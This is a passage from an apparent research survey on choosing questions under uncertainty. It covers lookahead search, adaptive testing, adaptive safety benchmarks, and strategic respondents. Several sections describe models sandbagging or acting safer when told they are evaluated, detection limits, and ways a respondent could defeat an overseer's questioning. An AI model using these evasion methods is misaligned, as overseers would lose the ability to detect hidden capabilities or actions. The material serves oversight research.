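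| Method | Success in Twenty Questions | Success in murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 57.7% | 27.6% |
| Tree search with hard elimination, after Hu and colleagues | 60.4% | 29.0% |
| The same tree search with softened beliefs | 90.1% | 33.0% |
| *CA-BED* | 82.9% | 46.0% |

Tree search with hard elimination barely beat direct prompting. Softening its beliefs and letting it stop at 80% confidence instead of certainty added 30 points in Twenty Questions at the same search depth. Hard elimination is fragile because a single misjudged answer permanently removes the true item. If the model misjudged 7% of answers, the true item would survive seven questions only 60% of the time. Hard elimination averaged 7.2 questions per game, and its success rate was close to 60%. The softened version averaged 12.8 questions, so it also had more chances to recover from a misjudged answer.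 The paper didn't test a one-step version, so these results don't show how much of any improvement came from lookahead.

In a further test, a separate reasoning model read the finished conversations and tried to name the answer. It solved 94.9% of the murder mysteries when it read the direct-prompting conversations, but only 43.0% when it read the *CA-BED* ones. The paper suggests this is because direct prompting often includes outright guesses, and a confirmed guess reveals the answer to any reader. Success rates in these games therefore reflect how well a method draws conclusions as well as how well it asks questions.

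### One step against several

Kriz and colleagues compared choosing a question by its own gain with choosing it by the estimated total gain after two or three questions, a comparison missing from *CA-BED*. They took 160 states from games of Twenty Questions about animals, at the start or up to ten questions in, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 propose four next questions for each. To estimate the total gain, they simulated eight continuations of up to five questions after each candidate, with GPT-5 choosing the later questions.

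One-step selection left the fewest animals after the first question, as expected. After two questions, two-step selection led with an average of about 25.8 animals left, compared with 28.0 for one-step selection. After three, three-step selection led with 18.0, compared with 20.3 for one-step selection. These leads are roughly 0.12 and 0.17 bits. The third question under one-step selection reduced the average from 28.0 to 20.3, or about 0.46 bits, so looking three questions ahead was worth a little more than a third of an extra question.

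Even this may overstate the lead, because Kriz and colleagues describe no second set of continuations for measuring the questions they had picked. If the same eight continuations both selected a question and measured its success, questions that happened to draw lucky continuations would inflate the lead. They also report that one-step and multi-step selection picked the same candidate only 20–40% of the time in the first few turns, and 60–70% of the time after eight to ten questions. Picking at random among four candidates would give 25%. The low early agreement could mean that the best opening depends on how far ahead one looks, or that eight continuations are too few to rank four questions of similar quality. They caution that the simulation covers only questions that GPT-5 proposed and relies on a limited number of samples, so it suggests that lookahead could help but doesn't establish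 that any way of choosing is optimal.

They also tested whether a model can learn to look ahead, so that it needs no search during the conversation. They trained three versions of the small Gemma model. The one-step version was rewarded only for the expected gain of its next question. The two-step and three-step versions were rewarded for the total expected gain over two or three questions, with each later gain counting half as much as the one before. All three then continued from the same 180 unfinished games. Over three questions, the two-step version gained about 0.017 bits more per question than the one-step version, or 0.05 bits in total. The one-step version averages about 0.48 bits per question over full games, so this is a 3 or 4% improvement. The three-step version gained slightly less than the two-step version, beating the one-step version by 0.012 bits per question.

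In another test, the models predicted facts about the hidden object partway through a game. After five questions, the three-step version was right 32.7% of the time and the one-step version 29.7%. After twenty questions, the figures were 43.4% and 43.8%, but these averages included only the games that had lasted that long. Kriz and colleagues call the benefits of multi-step training modest, in contrast to the large effect in their constructed diagnosis game, where one test revealed which other tests would be informative. Their error bars cover repeated evaluations of the same trained models, so the small differences between the two versions could also come from chance variation in training.

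One-step training was enough to produce a useful skill outside guessing games. A one-step model trained on synthetic diagnosis games asked simulated patients five questions, and a separate model made the diagnosis from the answers. In medical specialties outside the training set, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. Kriz and colleagues did not try the multi-step versions on this task.

### Better single questions

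If lookahead adds little, the quality of each question should explain much of the difference between good and bad games. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) had one copy of Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B identify an everyday object by questioning another copy, with no list of candidates and a limit of 50 questions. The researchers ran 858 games in each setting, one per object. Afterwards, a language model converted the answers into scores for concepts such as "metal", and they measured how far each answer shifted the resulting beliefs. When this shift was one standard deviation larger, the game was expected to be 43% shorter. With a cruder measure, based on a database of common-sense facts, the figure was 19%.

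Part of this relationship may be arithmetic. If every object takes about the same total information to identify, shorter games must have a higher gain per question. Hutson and colleagues' changes to the instructions are better evidence. Without restrictions, the model succeeded in 39.4% of games. It tended to ask runs of nearly identical questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then in New York, then in Germany. The measured gain fell as these runs went on. Forbidding two questions of the same type in a row raised success to 80.0%, and requiring open-ended questions, such as "What material is it made of?", raised it to 97.4%. Both rules are simple instructions that involve no simulated conversations.

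Richer answers also helped in *CA-BED*, but less reliably. Multiple-choice questions raised success in Twenty Questions from 82.9% to 89.2% and shortened the average game from 12.8 questions to 8.8. In the murder mysteries, they lowered success from 46.0% to 38.0%, apparently because the model could not write mutually exclusive answer options.

### What lookahead costs

Computing gains during a conversation is slow even when looking only one step ahead. In tests by Kriz and colleagues, the method of Choudhury and colleagues took 2,376 seconds per game, 61 times as long as the one-step model that Kriz and colleagues trained. A tree search multiplies the work, since even the two-step trees in the *CA-BED* experiments have 36 branches, compared with 6 for a single step. Training a model moves much of the computation to before the conversation. The one-step model took 250 training steps of about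 47 seconds each, or a little over three hours, about as long as five games with the slower method. Preparing the training games took further computation.

If an overseer can ask another question, doing so will usually be an easier way to get a third of a question's worth of information than looking ahead. Lookahead is easier to justify when the number of questions is fixed, or when each answer takes up an expert's time.

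The benefit of looking ahead also depends on the beliefs used in the simulation. Kriz and colleagues computed gains over a known list of 200 animals, with GPT-5 judging the answers, so their simulated questioner had unusually good information about what each answer would rule out. A questioner that relies on its own beliefs makes errors at the first simulated answer and carries them into its estimate of every later question.

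Taking the highest value among the follow-ups adds another error, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If three follow-up questions are equally good and the model's estimates of their gains have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, the highest estimate will be about 0.085 bits too high on average. This error is most of the 0.12-bit lead that lookahead had after two questions. It cancels out if it is the same for every opening, but otherwise the search favours openings whose follow-ups the model judges least reliably. *CA-BED* used the same depth for every tree, so its results don't show how quickly these errors grow with depth.

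Leaving out the true hypothesis can do more damage than failing to look far ahead. Kriz and colleagues trained two models, computing rewards over 100 varied animals for one and 100 mammals for the other, then had both guess animals of all kinds. The first solved 41.3% of games and the second 16.7%. With only mammals on the list, "Is it a mammal?" has an expected gain of zero, so training didn't reward the second model for asking it. An auditor whose list of suspected behaviours omits the real one has the same problem, and a deeper search over that list won't reveal the omission.

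## What does adaptive testing show about greedy question selection?

Examiners have used greedy question selection for decades. In a computerized adaptive test, a program chooses each question based on the answers so far, so strong test-takers skip most of the easy questions and weak ones skip most of the hard ones. The GMAT, an admission test for business schools, and the US licensing exam for nurses both work this way. This evidence comes from another field, but unlike the guessing games, it involves thousands of respondents who face the same questioner, and some of them have a reason to cheat. Researchers have recently begun to test language models adaptively too.

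### How the program picks a question

Before a test goes into use, its developers collect many people's answers to every question and fit a statistical model to them. In the two-parameter model, each question has a difficulty $b$, the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly, and a discrimination $a$, which determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. A test-taker with ability $\theta$ answers correctly with probability

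$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Developers usually set the scale so that the average ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. During the test, the program keeps a running estimate of the test-taker's ability, $\hat\theta$, which typically starts at 0. The standard greedy rule is to ask the unused question with the highest Fisher information at that estimate:

$$I(\hat\theta) = a^2\,P(\hat\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P(\hat\theta)\bigr)$$

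Fisher information measures how well a question distinguishes between neighbouring levels of ability. It is highest when the question's difficulty matches the estimate, and it grows with the square of the discrimination. Take three questions:

| Question | Discrimination | Difficulty | Information at ability 0 | Information at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
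| C | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

With an estimate of 0, the program asks question A. It then updates the estimate and repeats the calculation. The information from different questions adds up, and the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Sixteen questions that each provide 1.00 unit of information therefore reduce the standard error to 0.25, while sixteen that each provide 0.25 reduce it only to 0.5. In the version that *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes, the test ends when the standard error falls below a threshold.

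This is a favourable setting for greedy questioning. Under the model's assumptions, a test-taker's answers are independent of each other given their ability, so the problem of the two coins, where questions were useful only in combination, doesn't arise. If the ability were known, the best 20 questions would be the 20 that give the most information at that level, and the greedy rule would find them. The rule has faults because the ability is unknown when the program chooses questions, and because the program uses the same bank of questions for everyone.

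### Poor early estimates

Suppose the test-taker's true ability is 2. The program starts with an estimate of 0 and asks question A, which would provide 1.00 unit of information if that estimate were correct but provides only 0.07 at the true ability. Question B, which is less discriminating, would have provided more. The most discriminating questions lose the most value when the estimate is wrong, and the greedy rule prefers them from the start, when the estimate is least reliable.

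Chang and Ying (1996), in *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, proposed judging a question by how well it separates the current estimate from all plausible abilities, not just neighbouring ones. For an alternative ability $\theta$, they measure this by

$$K(\theta) = P(\hat\theta)\ln\frac{P(\hat\theta)}{P(\theta)} + \bigl(1 - P(\hat\theta)\bigr)\ln\frac{1 - P(\hat\theta)}{1 - P(\theta)}$$

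Their program adds up $K$ over an interval around the estimate and asks the question with the largest total. The interval shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers, so the rule gradually turns into the Fisher rule. In a first simulation, it had substantially less average bias than the Fisher rule at three of eight ability levels, all well below average, and did about as well or slightly better at the rest. In a second, with 254 questions from a US reading assessment, it clearly reduced the squared error at only one of four ability levels. At the other three, it helped only on the early questions, and after about 30 questions there was essentially no difference between the two rules.

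Even that benefit depends on the question bank. *Item Selection Rules in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Barrada, Olea and colleagues, 2009) compared six rules on simulated banks of 500 questions, with 5,000 simulated test-takers per bank. Chang and Ying's rule was about as accurate as the Fisher rule when difficulty and discrimination were unrelated. When harder questions tended to be more discriminating, as is common in practice, it was no more accurate than the Fisher rule and sometimes less so. It also tended to pick more discriminating questions than the Fisher rule did, so it didn't save them for later.

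### Saving the best questions for later

In 1999, Chang and Ying proposed a method that saves the most discriminating questions for the end of the test, when the program has a good estimate of the test-taker's ability. The developers sort the question bank into layers by discrimination and divide the test into the same number of stages. The program uses one layer per stage, from least to most discriminating, and picks questions whose difficulty is close to the current estimate. This combines planned and greedy questioning, because the order of the layers is fixed in advance but the choice within each layer depends on the test-taker's earlier answers.

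Barrada and colleagues tested a new rule that produces a similar order without layers. It multiplies a question's information across a range of plausible abilities instead of adding it up, which penalizes questions that are excellent at one level and useless at others. On tests of more than five questions, it was more accurate than the Fisher rule and gave different test-takers fewer questions in common. The gain in accuracy was very small when difficulty and discrimination were unrelated, and larger when they were correlated.

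The two rules reached this similar accuracy with questions in very different orders. Over the first five questions, how often one rule used a question was almost unrelated to how often the other did (a correlation of −0.03), but after 20 questions the correlation was 0.71. As in the guessing games, many different orders are nearly equally informative, so test developers can often choose one for other reasons, such as security, without losing much precision.

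### The same questions again and again

A greedy program with a fixed starting point always asks the same first question. The second question is one of two, depending on whether the first answer was correct, and the third is one of at most four. The first five questions of every test therefore come from a set of at most 31, however large the bank is. Test-takers can memorise these questions and pass them on, while much of the bank goes unused.

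Barrada and colleagues measure this problem by the overlap rate, the average share of questions that two test-takers have in common. With 20 questions from a bank of 500, the rate can't be lower than 4%. All six rules they tested had more overlap than test developers usually accept. The two rules with the lowest error, which weight each ability level by how well it fits the answers so far, had more overlap than the Fisher rule. The more accurate rules were generally less secure, though the multiplying rule was the main exception.

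The usual remedy is exposure control. Developers limit how many test-takers may see a question, or have the program draw at random from the most informative ones. Chang and Choe (2025), in *Bayesian information theoretic model-averaging stochastic item selection for computer adaptive testing*, go further and make every unused question possible at every step. (This is Joshua Chang, not the Hua-Hua Chang of the earlier methods.) For each question $i$, the program predicts how far the estimate after that question would still be from the estimate that the full bank would give. It calls this distance $\Delta_i$ and draws the next question with probability

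$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{-\Delta_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j}}$$

If three questions remain, with distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5, a greedy program always selects the first. The stochastic program selects the first 44% of the time, the second 40% and the third 16%.

Chang and Choe tested this on a questionnaire about people's ability to work, designed to inform US decisions on disability benefits, with 500 simulated respondents at each of 13 ability levels. The stochastic rule used every question in the bank, and its accuracy was the most consistently good of the six rules, although no rule was best everywhere. The Fisher rule and Chang and Ying's rule had the smallest standard errors, but these understated their actual errors. A test that stops at a target standard error would therefore end too early under either rule.

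So randomness did not measurably reduce precision here. That may not hold for a large bank in which only a few questions are very informative. Under this formula, a question whose distance is one unit higher is still drawn 37% as often, so thousands of mediocre questions would usually be drawn instead of the handful of good ones. Chang and Choe caution that results may vary with other tests. They hope that varied questions will make the questionnaire harder to game, but their simulated respondents all answered honestly.

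### Failing on purpose

Many test-takers want to review their answers and correct mistakes. Howard Wainer described in 1993 how test-takers can exploit this on an adaptive test. They deliberately give wrong answers, so the program lowers its estimate of their ability and asks easier and easier questions. At the end, they go back and correct all the answers.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated 10,000 test-takers on a 30-question test. When honest test-takers couldn't review their answers, the root-mean-square error was 0.22 and the average bias was zero. When all test-takers used the Wainer strategy with unlimited review, the error rose to 0.87 and scores were 0.13 too high on average. Individual gains and losses were large. Able test-takers tended to gain and weak ones to lose, though a few able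 ones also lost. Answering at random before the review inflated scores more, by 0.21, and takes less effort than working out the right answer in order to avoid it.

Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They calculated that able cheaters always lose, because correct answers to easy questions are weak evidence of high ability. Less able cheaters can gain at most 0.2 units, and a single mistake usually loses them more than that.

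Differences in scoring may explain much of this disagreement. Suppose that all 30 questions have a difficulty of −3 and a discrimination of 1, and that a cheater with ability 1 then corrects their answers. The chance of getting all 30 right is about 58%. Maximum-likelihood scoring, which picks the ability that makes the answers most probable, gives no finite score for a perfect test, because a higher ability always fits better. Cui and colleagues assigned such tests a score of 3.5, which would be 2.5 too high for this cheater. With one mistake, the score is −3 + ln 29, or about 0.37, which is too low. If the scoring instead starts by assuming that abilities follow the normal distribution, even a perfect test scores only about 0.71, so the cheater's score is too low with or without a mistake.

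Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999) used simulated and live tests in *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*. They found that trying to raise scores through the review option inflated them in some cases and deflated them in others. The outcome depended on the scoring method, the test-taker's ability, the precision of the estimate, how well the test-taker carried out the strategy, and the decision the score was used for.

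### Reading the questioner's estimate

A second strategy, which Kingsbury described in 1996, uses the questions as clues. If the next question is noticeably easier, the program has probably marked the last answer wrong, so the test-taker goes back and changes it. Cui and colleagues assumed that this helps the test-taker rule out one of five options, which raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 25%. They then tested both strategies under several limits on review:

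| Answers open to review | Typical error, Wainer | Average inflation, Wainer | Average inflation, Kingsbury |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| At most five changes, with adjusted scoring | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Within two blocks of 15 | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Within three blocks of 10 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Within six blocks of 5 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

With block review, test-takers can change answers only until they start the next block. The program then chooses the next block's first question using the corrected answers, so deliberate mistakes affect the choice of only a few questions. With six blocks, this practically eliminates the effect of the Wainer strategy. It doesn't reduce the gain from the Kingsbury strategy, but that gain is already small.

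Real test-takers may not gain from using question difficulty as a clue to which answers to change. Vispoel, Clough and Bleiler (2005), in *A Closer Look at Using Judgments of Item Difficulty to Change Answers*, compared six ways of doing this. People did best on average when they reviewed their answers in the usual way, and even the best of the six strategies produced no average gain. But people are poor at judging which of two questions is harder, and a language model that has seen many test questions might do better.

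Standard benchmarks don't let a model change its earlier answers, so the Wainer strategy doesn't directly apply to them. It could work against an overseer who chooses follow-up questions based on a model's early statements, then lets the model correct those statements but doesn't choose new questions in response. Game theory addresses the more general problem of how a strategic respondent can exploit a predictable questioner.

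### Adaptive benchmarks for language models

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions for AI models, often thousands of questions long. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then used the Fisher rule to choose questions for six other models at many points during training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, questions chosen this way predicted a model's ranking on a related benchmark better than fifty times as many randomly chosen questions. The scores also fluctuated less from one point in training to the next.

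Some of this improvement came from better scoring rather than better questions. With ten questions per benchmark, predicted rankings were off by an average of 20.0 places when Hofmann and colleagues scored random questions by the share of correct answers. Scoring random questions with the two-parameter model reduced this error to 14.1 places, and adding greedy selection reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, greedy selection made almost no difference to the ranking error (8.3 against 8.4 places), though it still more than halved the fluctuation. Greedy selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a set of 100, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

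*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test calibrated on more than 3,000 models. It needed only 41 of the 5,600 questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to estimate a model's ability with an average error of 0.157. The program draws at random from the five most informative questions, so the test can be this short without being fully predictable.

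For oversight, safety benchmarks are more relevant. They test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, looked for the smallest number of questions at which the Fisher rule ranked models almost as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90:

| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions used | Correlation, Fisher rule | Correlation, random selection |
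|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On the first four benchmarks, the Fisher rule needed 80% to 99.9% fewer questions than the full set. On HarmBench, random selection did just as well. On SafetyBench, the Fisher rule never reached the target, while random selection reached it with about 556 questions.

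One possible reason is that greedy selection is sensitive to calibration errors. For SafetyBench, Spagliardi and colleagues had results from only 29 models and set 10 aside for testing, which left 19 for estimating the difficulty and discrimination of thousands of questions. Some questions will look highly discriminating by chance, and the greedy rule favors those questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the WMDP data came from equally few models and the rule did reach the target there.

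Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured the calibration problem. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating questions based on one half, and checked them on the other. The questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A statistical correction that pulls extreme values towards the average raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

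With the corrected values and up to 192 models, about ten adaptive questions estimated the full scores on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. But at 50 questions, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Greedy selection therefore helps most when an overseer can ask only a few questions and has good data on how other models answered them.

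*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that the share of selected questions a system passes may not resemble its score on the full benchmark. The Fisher rule picks questions that the model has an even chance of passing, so strong and weak models may both pass about half. Memorisation is also a risk. A six-question test with a fixed start and no randomness can use at most 63 different questions, about 1% of AIR-Bench, so a developer could train a model to give safe answers to just those.

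### Models that underperform deliberately

A model may also have a reason to do badly. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as deliberately suppressing a demonstrated capability on an evaluation. One way to detect it comes from tests for faked memory loss. On multiple-choice questions, people who don't know the answers score at chance, so anyone who scores far below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. But when the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* were told to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the first of four options scores about 25%, the same as guessing.

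No published study seems to have run an adaptive test on a model trained to underperform. The closest is by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who studied models that act safer than usual during a test. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. They then used a person-fit statistic, which flags answer patterns that are improbable for a model of the estimated ability, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, the statistic detected 90% of the runs in which the model was cautious in only one category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It detected only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, while a 40-question comparison with the model's earlier results detected 84% of them.

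The person-fit results come from a fixed set of 196 questions and a sample of 100, not from a short adaptive test. If a model has a 98% chance of passing an easy question, a failure is 49 times less likely than a pass, so it stands out. If a pass and a failure are equally likely on every question, no pattern of answers is surprising. The more closely the Fisher rule matches questions to the model's apparent ability, the less evidence there is to detect that the ability is faked.

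Consistent underperformance is even harder to detect. If a model with ability 2 answers every question as a model with ability 0 would, the estimate settles near 0 and the standard error shrinks as usual. The answers alone can't reveal the difference, however the questions are chosen, so the comparison with earlier results was necessary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their tests may also miss a model trained to evade them.

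## How can a strategic respondent exploit a predictable questioner?

Expected information gain depends on a model of how answers relate to the truth, and a strategic respondent can make that model wrong. The respondent can give the same answers whether or not it has something to hide. It can also hide things where the questioner will look last, steer follow-up questions towards something harmless, or use up the available questions before the questioner has finished.

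Suppose an overseer thinks it equally likely that a model did or didn't delete a log file. It asks a question that it believes a guilty model would answer yes 90% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, so it expects to gain 0.53 bits of information. But if a guilty model answers as an innocent one would, the answer carries no information. An overseer who doesn't realize this will usually hear no and become 90% sure that the model is innocent, although the chance is still one in two. Under the logarithmic scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used for judges, asking the question lowers the overseer's score by 0.74 bits on average.

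Expected gain is especially fragile in this way because the questioner uses the same model twice, once to predict the answers and once to update its beliefs, as Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out. They treat the choice of a scientific experiment as a game against an adversary who distorts the results. If the adversary can distort them without limit, it makes them independent of the truth and the gain falls to zero. If its total distortion has a limit, the questioner's best response is to discount every answer:

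$$p_{\text{new}}(h) \propto p(h)\,p(a \mid h)^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

The questioner should make $\alpha$ smaller the less it trusts its model. With $\alpha = 1/2$, an answer that is nine times as likely from an innocent model counts as only three times as likely. A "no" then makes the overseer 75% sure of innocence instead of 90%. This reduces the loss against the strategic model from 0.74 bits to 0.21, but also reduces the gain with an honest model from 0.53 bits to 0.43. The questioner must choose $\alpha$ before seeing any answers.

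An adversary that can add only a limited amount of distortion does best to target the most informative questions, which are the ones a greedy questioner prefers. This adversary is a mathematical device for handling bad models of experiments, but a respondent who can tell only a few lies has the same incentive.

### Hiding where the questioner looks last

A respondent who can predict the order of the questions can exploit it without lying. In *Game of Thought*, Cui and colleagues give an example with three items: "Oppenheimer", "Alan Turing" and "A Beautiful Mind". The questioner may ask "Related to codes?", "Is it a movie?" or "Is it a person?" Each question gets a no for exactly one item ("Oppenheimer" counts as both a movie and a person), so a no ends the search, while a yes leaves two items and makes a second question necessary. A respondent who knows which question comes first can prolong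 the search by choosing an item that gets a yes.

If the questioner always opens with "Related to codes?", the hider avoids "Oppenheimer" and forces two questions every time. If the questioner picks its opening at random, any item the hider chooses has a one-in-three chance of discovery on the first question, so the average is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 1 + \frac{2}{3} \times 2 = \frac{5}{3}$$

The hider can't raise this average, even if it knows the probabilities. The questioner can't lower it either if the hider picks its item at random. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. In general, the questioner looks for the random mixture of strategies $x$ that minimizes the expected number of questions $u$ against the hider's best reply $y$:

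$$\min_x \max_y u(x, y)$$

All three opening questions have the same expected gain, 0.92 bits, so they tie under both greedy questioning and lookahead. A strategic respondent can exploit a program that breaks ties by taking the first question on its list, but not one that breaks them at random.

Randomness doesn't help if the questioner can't ask the right question. If the questioner may open only with the question about codes or the one about movies, the hider chooses "A Beautiful Mind", which gets a yes to both, and the search always takes two questions. Predictability does no harm when every item takes the same number of questions to find. With eight items and no restrictions on the questions, repeated halving takes exactly three questions whichever item the hider chooses, and no strategy has a better worst case.

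For larger games, Cui and colleagues compute an approximate equilibrium before each question:

1. A language model simulates possible questions and answers, as in the tree search of Hu and colleagues, with three candidate questions at a time and a depth of three.
2. Where the simulation stops, the program estimates the number of questions still needed as the base-2 logarithm of the number of items left.
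3. The program solves the resulting game, in which the hider may choose again among all the items that fit the answers so far. This may seem too generous to the hider, but it stops the program from relying on a guess about where the hider went earlier.
4. The program draws its next question at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

They compared this method with the information-gain lookahead of Hu and colleagues, giving both the same candidate questions. The table shows the average number of questions needed for the item that was hardest for each method to find, with GPT-4.1 proposing the questions:

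| Hidden item | Equilibrium search | Information-gain lookahead | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 136 common items | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
| One of 128 mixed items | 11.8 | 13 | 16.2 |
| One of 25 cat and dog breeds | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| One of 100 diseases | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| One of 59 car faults | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |

Lookahead did worse than direct prompting on the breeds, so improving the average search can lengthen the worst one. Still, equilibrium search saved at most between one and two questions. Poor questions lengthened the search more than predictability did, since perfectly even splits would find any of the 100 diseases in seven questions. When Cui and colleagues replaced the language model's questions with random splits of the 136 items, equilibrium search saved 1.2 questions with 40/60 splits and 3.4 with 25/75 splits.

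The difference was larger when some items mattered more than others, as when a doctor must find a dangerous disease quickly. Equilibrium search reduced the worst weighted question count (the number of questions multiplied by the item's importance) by 16–34% according to the published figures, though the paper's summary gives 15–40%. Some of this reduction is unrelated to randomness, because information-gain lookahead ignores the weights.

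Looking further ahead hardly helped the information-gain method. On the 25 breeds, Cui and colleagues let it search the whole game instead of three questions deep. Its worst case didn't change in three of four combinations of model and prompt, and fell from nine questions to eight in the fourth. Equilibrium search improved in all four, in one case from 7.4 questions to 5.64. The information-gain method plans for an item picked at random and always plays the same way. Some items take longest to find however far ahead it searches, and the hider can pick one. Planning alone therefore doesn't protect a questioner from a respondent who knows the plan. A planner that minimized its own longest search might do better without any randomness, but the experiments didn't include one.

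The protection made little difference to the average number of questions when diseases occurred roughly as often as in a set of real cases. Cui and colleagues calculated the hider's best choice by running each method against every item, with truthful answers throughout, and reporting the worst result. They didn't test whether an AI system would find that hiding place itself.

### Steering the follow-up questions

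An adaptive questioner chooses each question based on earlier answers, so the respondent can accept a loss on an early answer to get an easier question later. Test-takers do this when they fail early questions on purpose, as did the agent in the earlier example when it named the wrong server. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) analyses the problem for economic experiments, where participants usually know the procedure and earn money from their answers.

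In a simplified version of one of their examples, an experimenter wants to know how likely a participant thinks each of two outcomes is. The participant privately believes outcome 2 has a 70% chance. In the first round, he picks an outcome and will receive $1 if it happens. The experimenter then makes that outcome more expensive and the other one cheaper, to find the price at which he switches. In the second round, he can therefore choose between a payout of $0.75 on the outcome he picked first and $1.50 on the other one. The experimenter pays out only one of the two rounds, chosen at random.

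An honest participant picks outcome 2 in both rounds. These choices are worth $0.70 and about $0.53 to him, an average of $0.61. A strategic participant picks outcome 1 first, which is worth only $0.30, but this lets him choose a payout of $1.50 on outcome 2 in the second round, which is worth $1.05. His average is about $0.68. The experimenter wrongly concludes that he thinks outcome 1 is more likely, and bases the next question on that mistake.

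A questioner can sometimes recover the truth even when the respondent steers the questions. In another example, the experimenter offers a rising sum of money as an alternative to a lottery ticket, and stops when the participant takes the money. Participants gain by holding out past the sum they would truly accept. But those who value the lottery more hold out for a higher sum, so an experimenter who understands the incentive can work backwards from the inflated figure to the true one. The experimenter can also remove the incentive by making the payment depend, in a suitable way, only on the final decision. Participants will then answer honestly even if the experimenter repeatedly halves the range of possible sums.

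An overseer of AI systems rarely has either remedy, because it doesn't know the model's exact objectives and can't pay the model to be honest. The respondents in this theory are people with known incentives. No published experiment appears to show a language model predicting an information-gain questioner's next question and answering in a way that changes it.

### Lying to use up the questions

The mathematicians Stanisław Ulam and Alfréd Rényi independently proposed a version of Twenty Questions in which the respondent may lie a limited number of times. Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the respondent may lie once. The answer is 25, compared with 20 if the respondent never lies. Andrzej Pelc proved this in 1987, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a simpler proof.

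A counting argument shows why fewer won't do. With $q$ questions, the respondent can answer for any given number in $q + 1$ ways: truthfully throughout, or with a lie on any one of the $q$ questions. Each way produces a different sequence of answers, and no two numbers may share a sequence, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. There are only $2^q$ sequences, so for $n$ numbers

$$n(q + 1) \le 2^q$$

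For a million numbers and 24 questions, the left side is 25 million and the right side about 16.8 million. With 25 questions, the left side is 26 million and the right side about 33.6 million.

The same count tells the questioner how to play. Elwyn Berlekamp, another mathematician, gave each remaining candidate a weight equal to the number of ways the respondent could still answer if that candidate were the true one. With $j$ questions left, a candidate that fits every answer so far has a weight of $j + 1$. A candidate that contradicts exactly one answer has a weight of 1, because the respondent would have used up its lie. If there are $a$ candidates of the first kind and $b$ of the second, the total is

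$$w_j(a, b) = a(j + 1) + b$$

For any question, the weights left after a yes and after a no add up to the current total. If the total is more than $2^j$, the respondent wins by always giving the answer that leaves more weight. It doesn't need to have a number in mind, as long as some number still fits all but at most one of its answers. The questioner should therefore choose questions that divide the weight evenly.

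In the game with a million numbers, the questioner first asks for each of the number's 20 binary digits. One number then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. With five questions left, the total weight is 6 + 20 = 26, below the limit of 32. Osthus and Watkinson add six dummy candidates to bring the weight up to 32, then ask whether the number is either the leading one or one of 11 others. Both answers leave a weight of exactly 16, and the questioner continues in this way until one candidate is left. Asking only about the leading number could fail, because a no would leave 21 candidates with four questions to go, and four questions can separate only 16.

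This rule is greedy, since it looks only one answer ahead. Like EC², it works because its score already accounts for the lies that could still come. Osthus and Watkinson's strategy takes at most two more questions than the best strategy. The questioner can need slightly more questions than the counting bound suggests, because whole candidates don't always split evenly. For five numbers, the bound permits five questions, but the questioner needs six.

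The respondent can also use up the overseer's questions without lying. If the overseer can ask only 20 questions to find one number among a million, and one answer might be a lie, it is left with 21 candidates even when every answer is true.

### How much lying a questioner can tolerate

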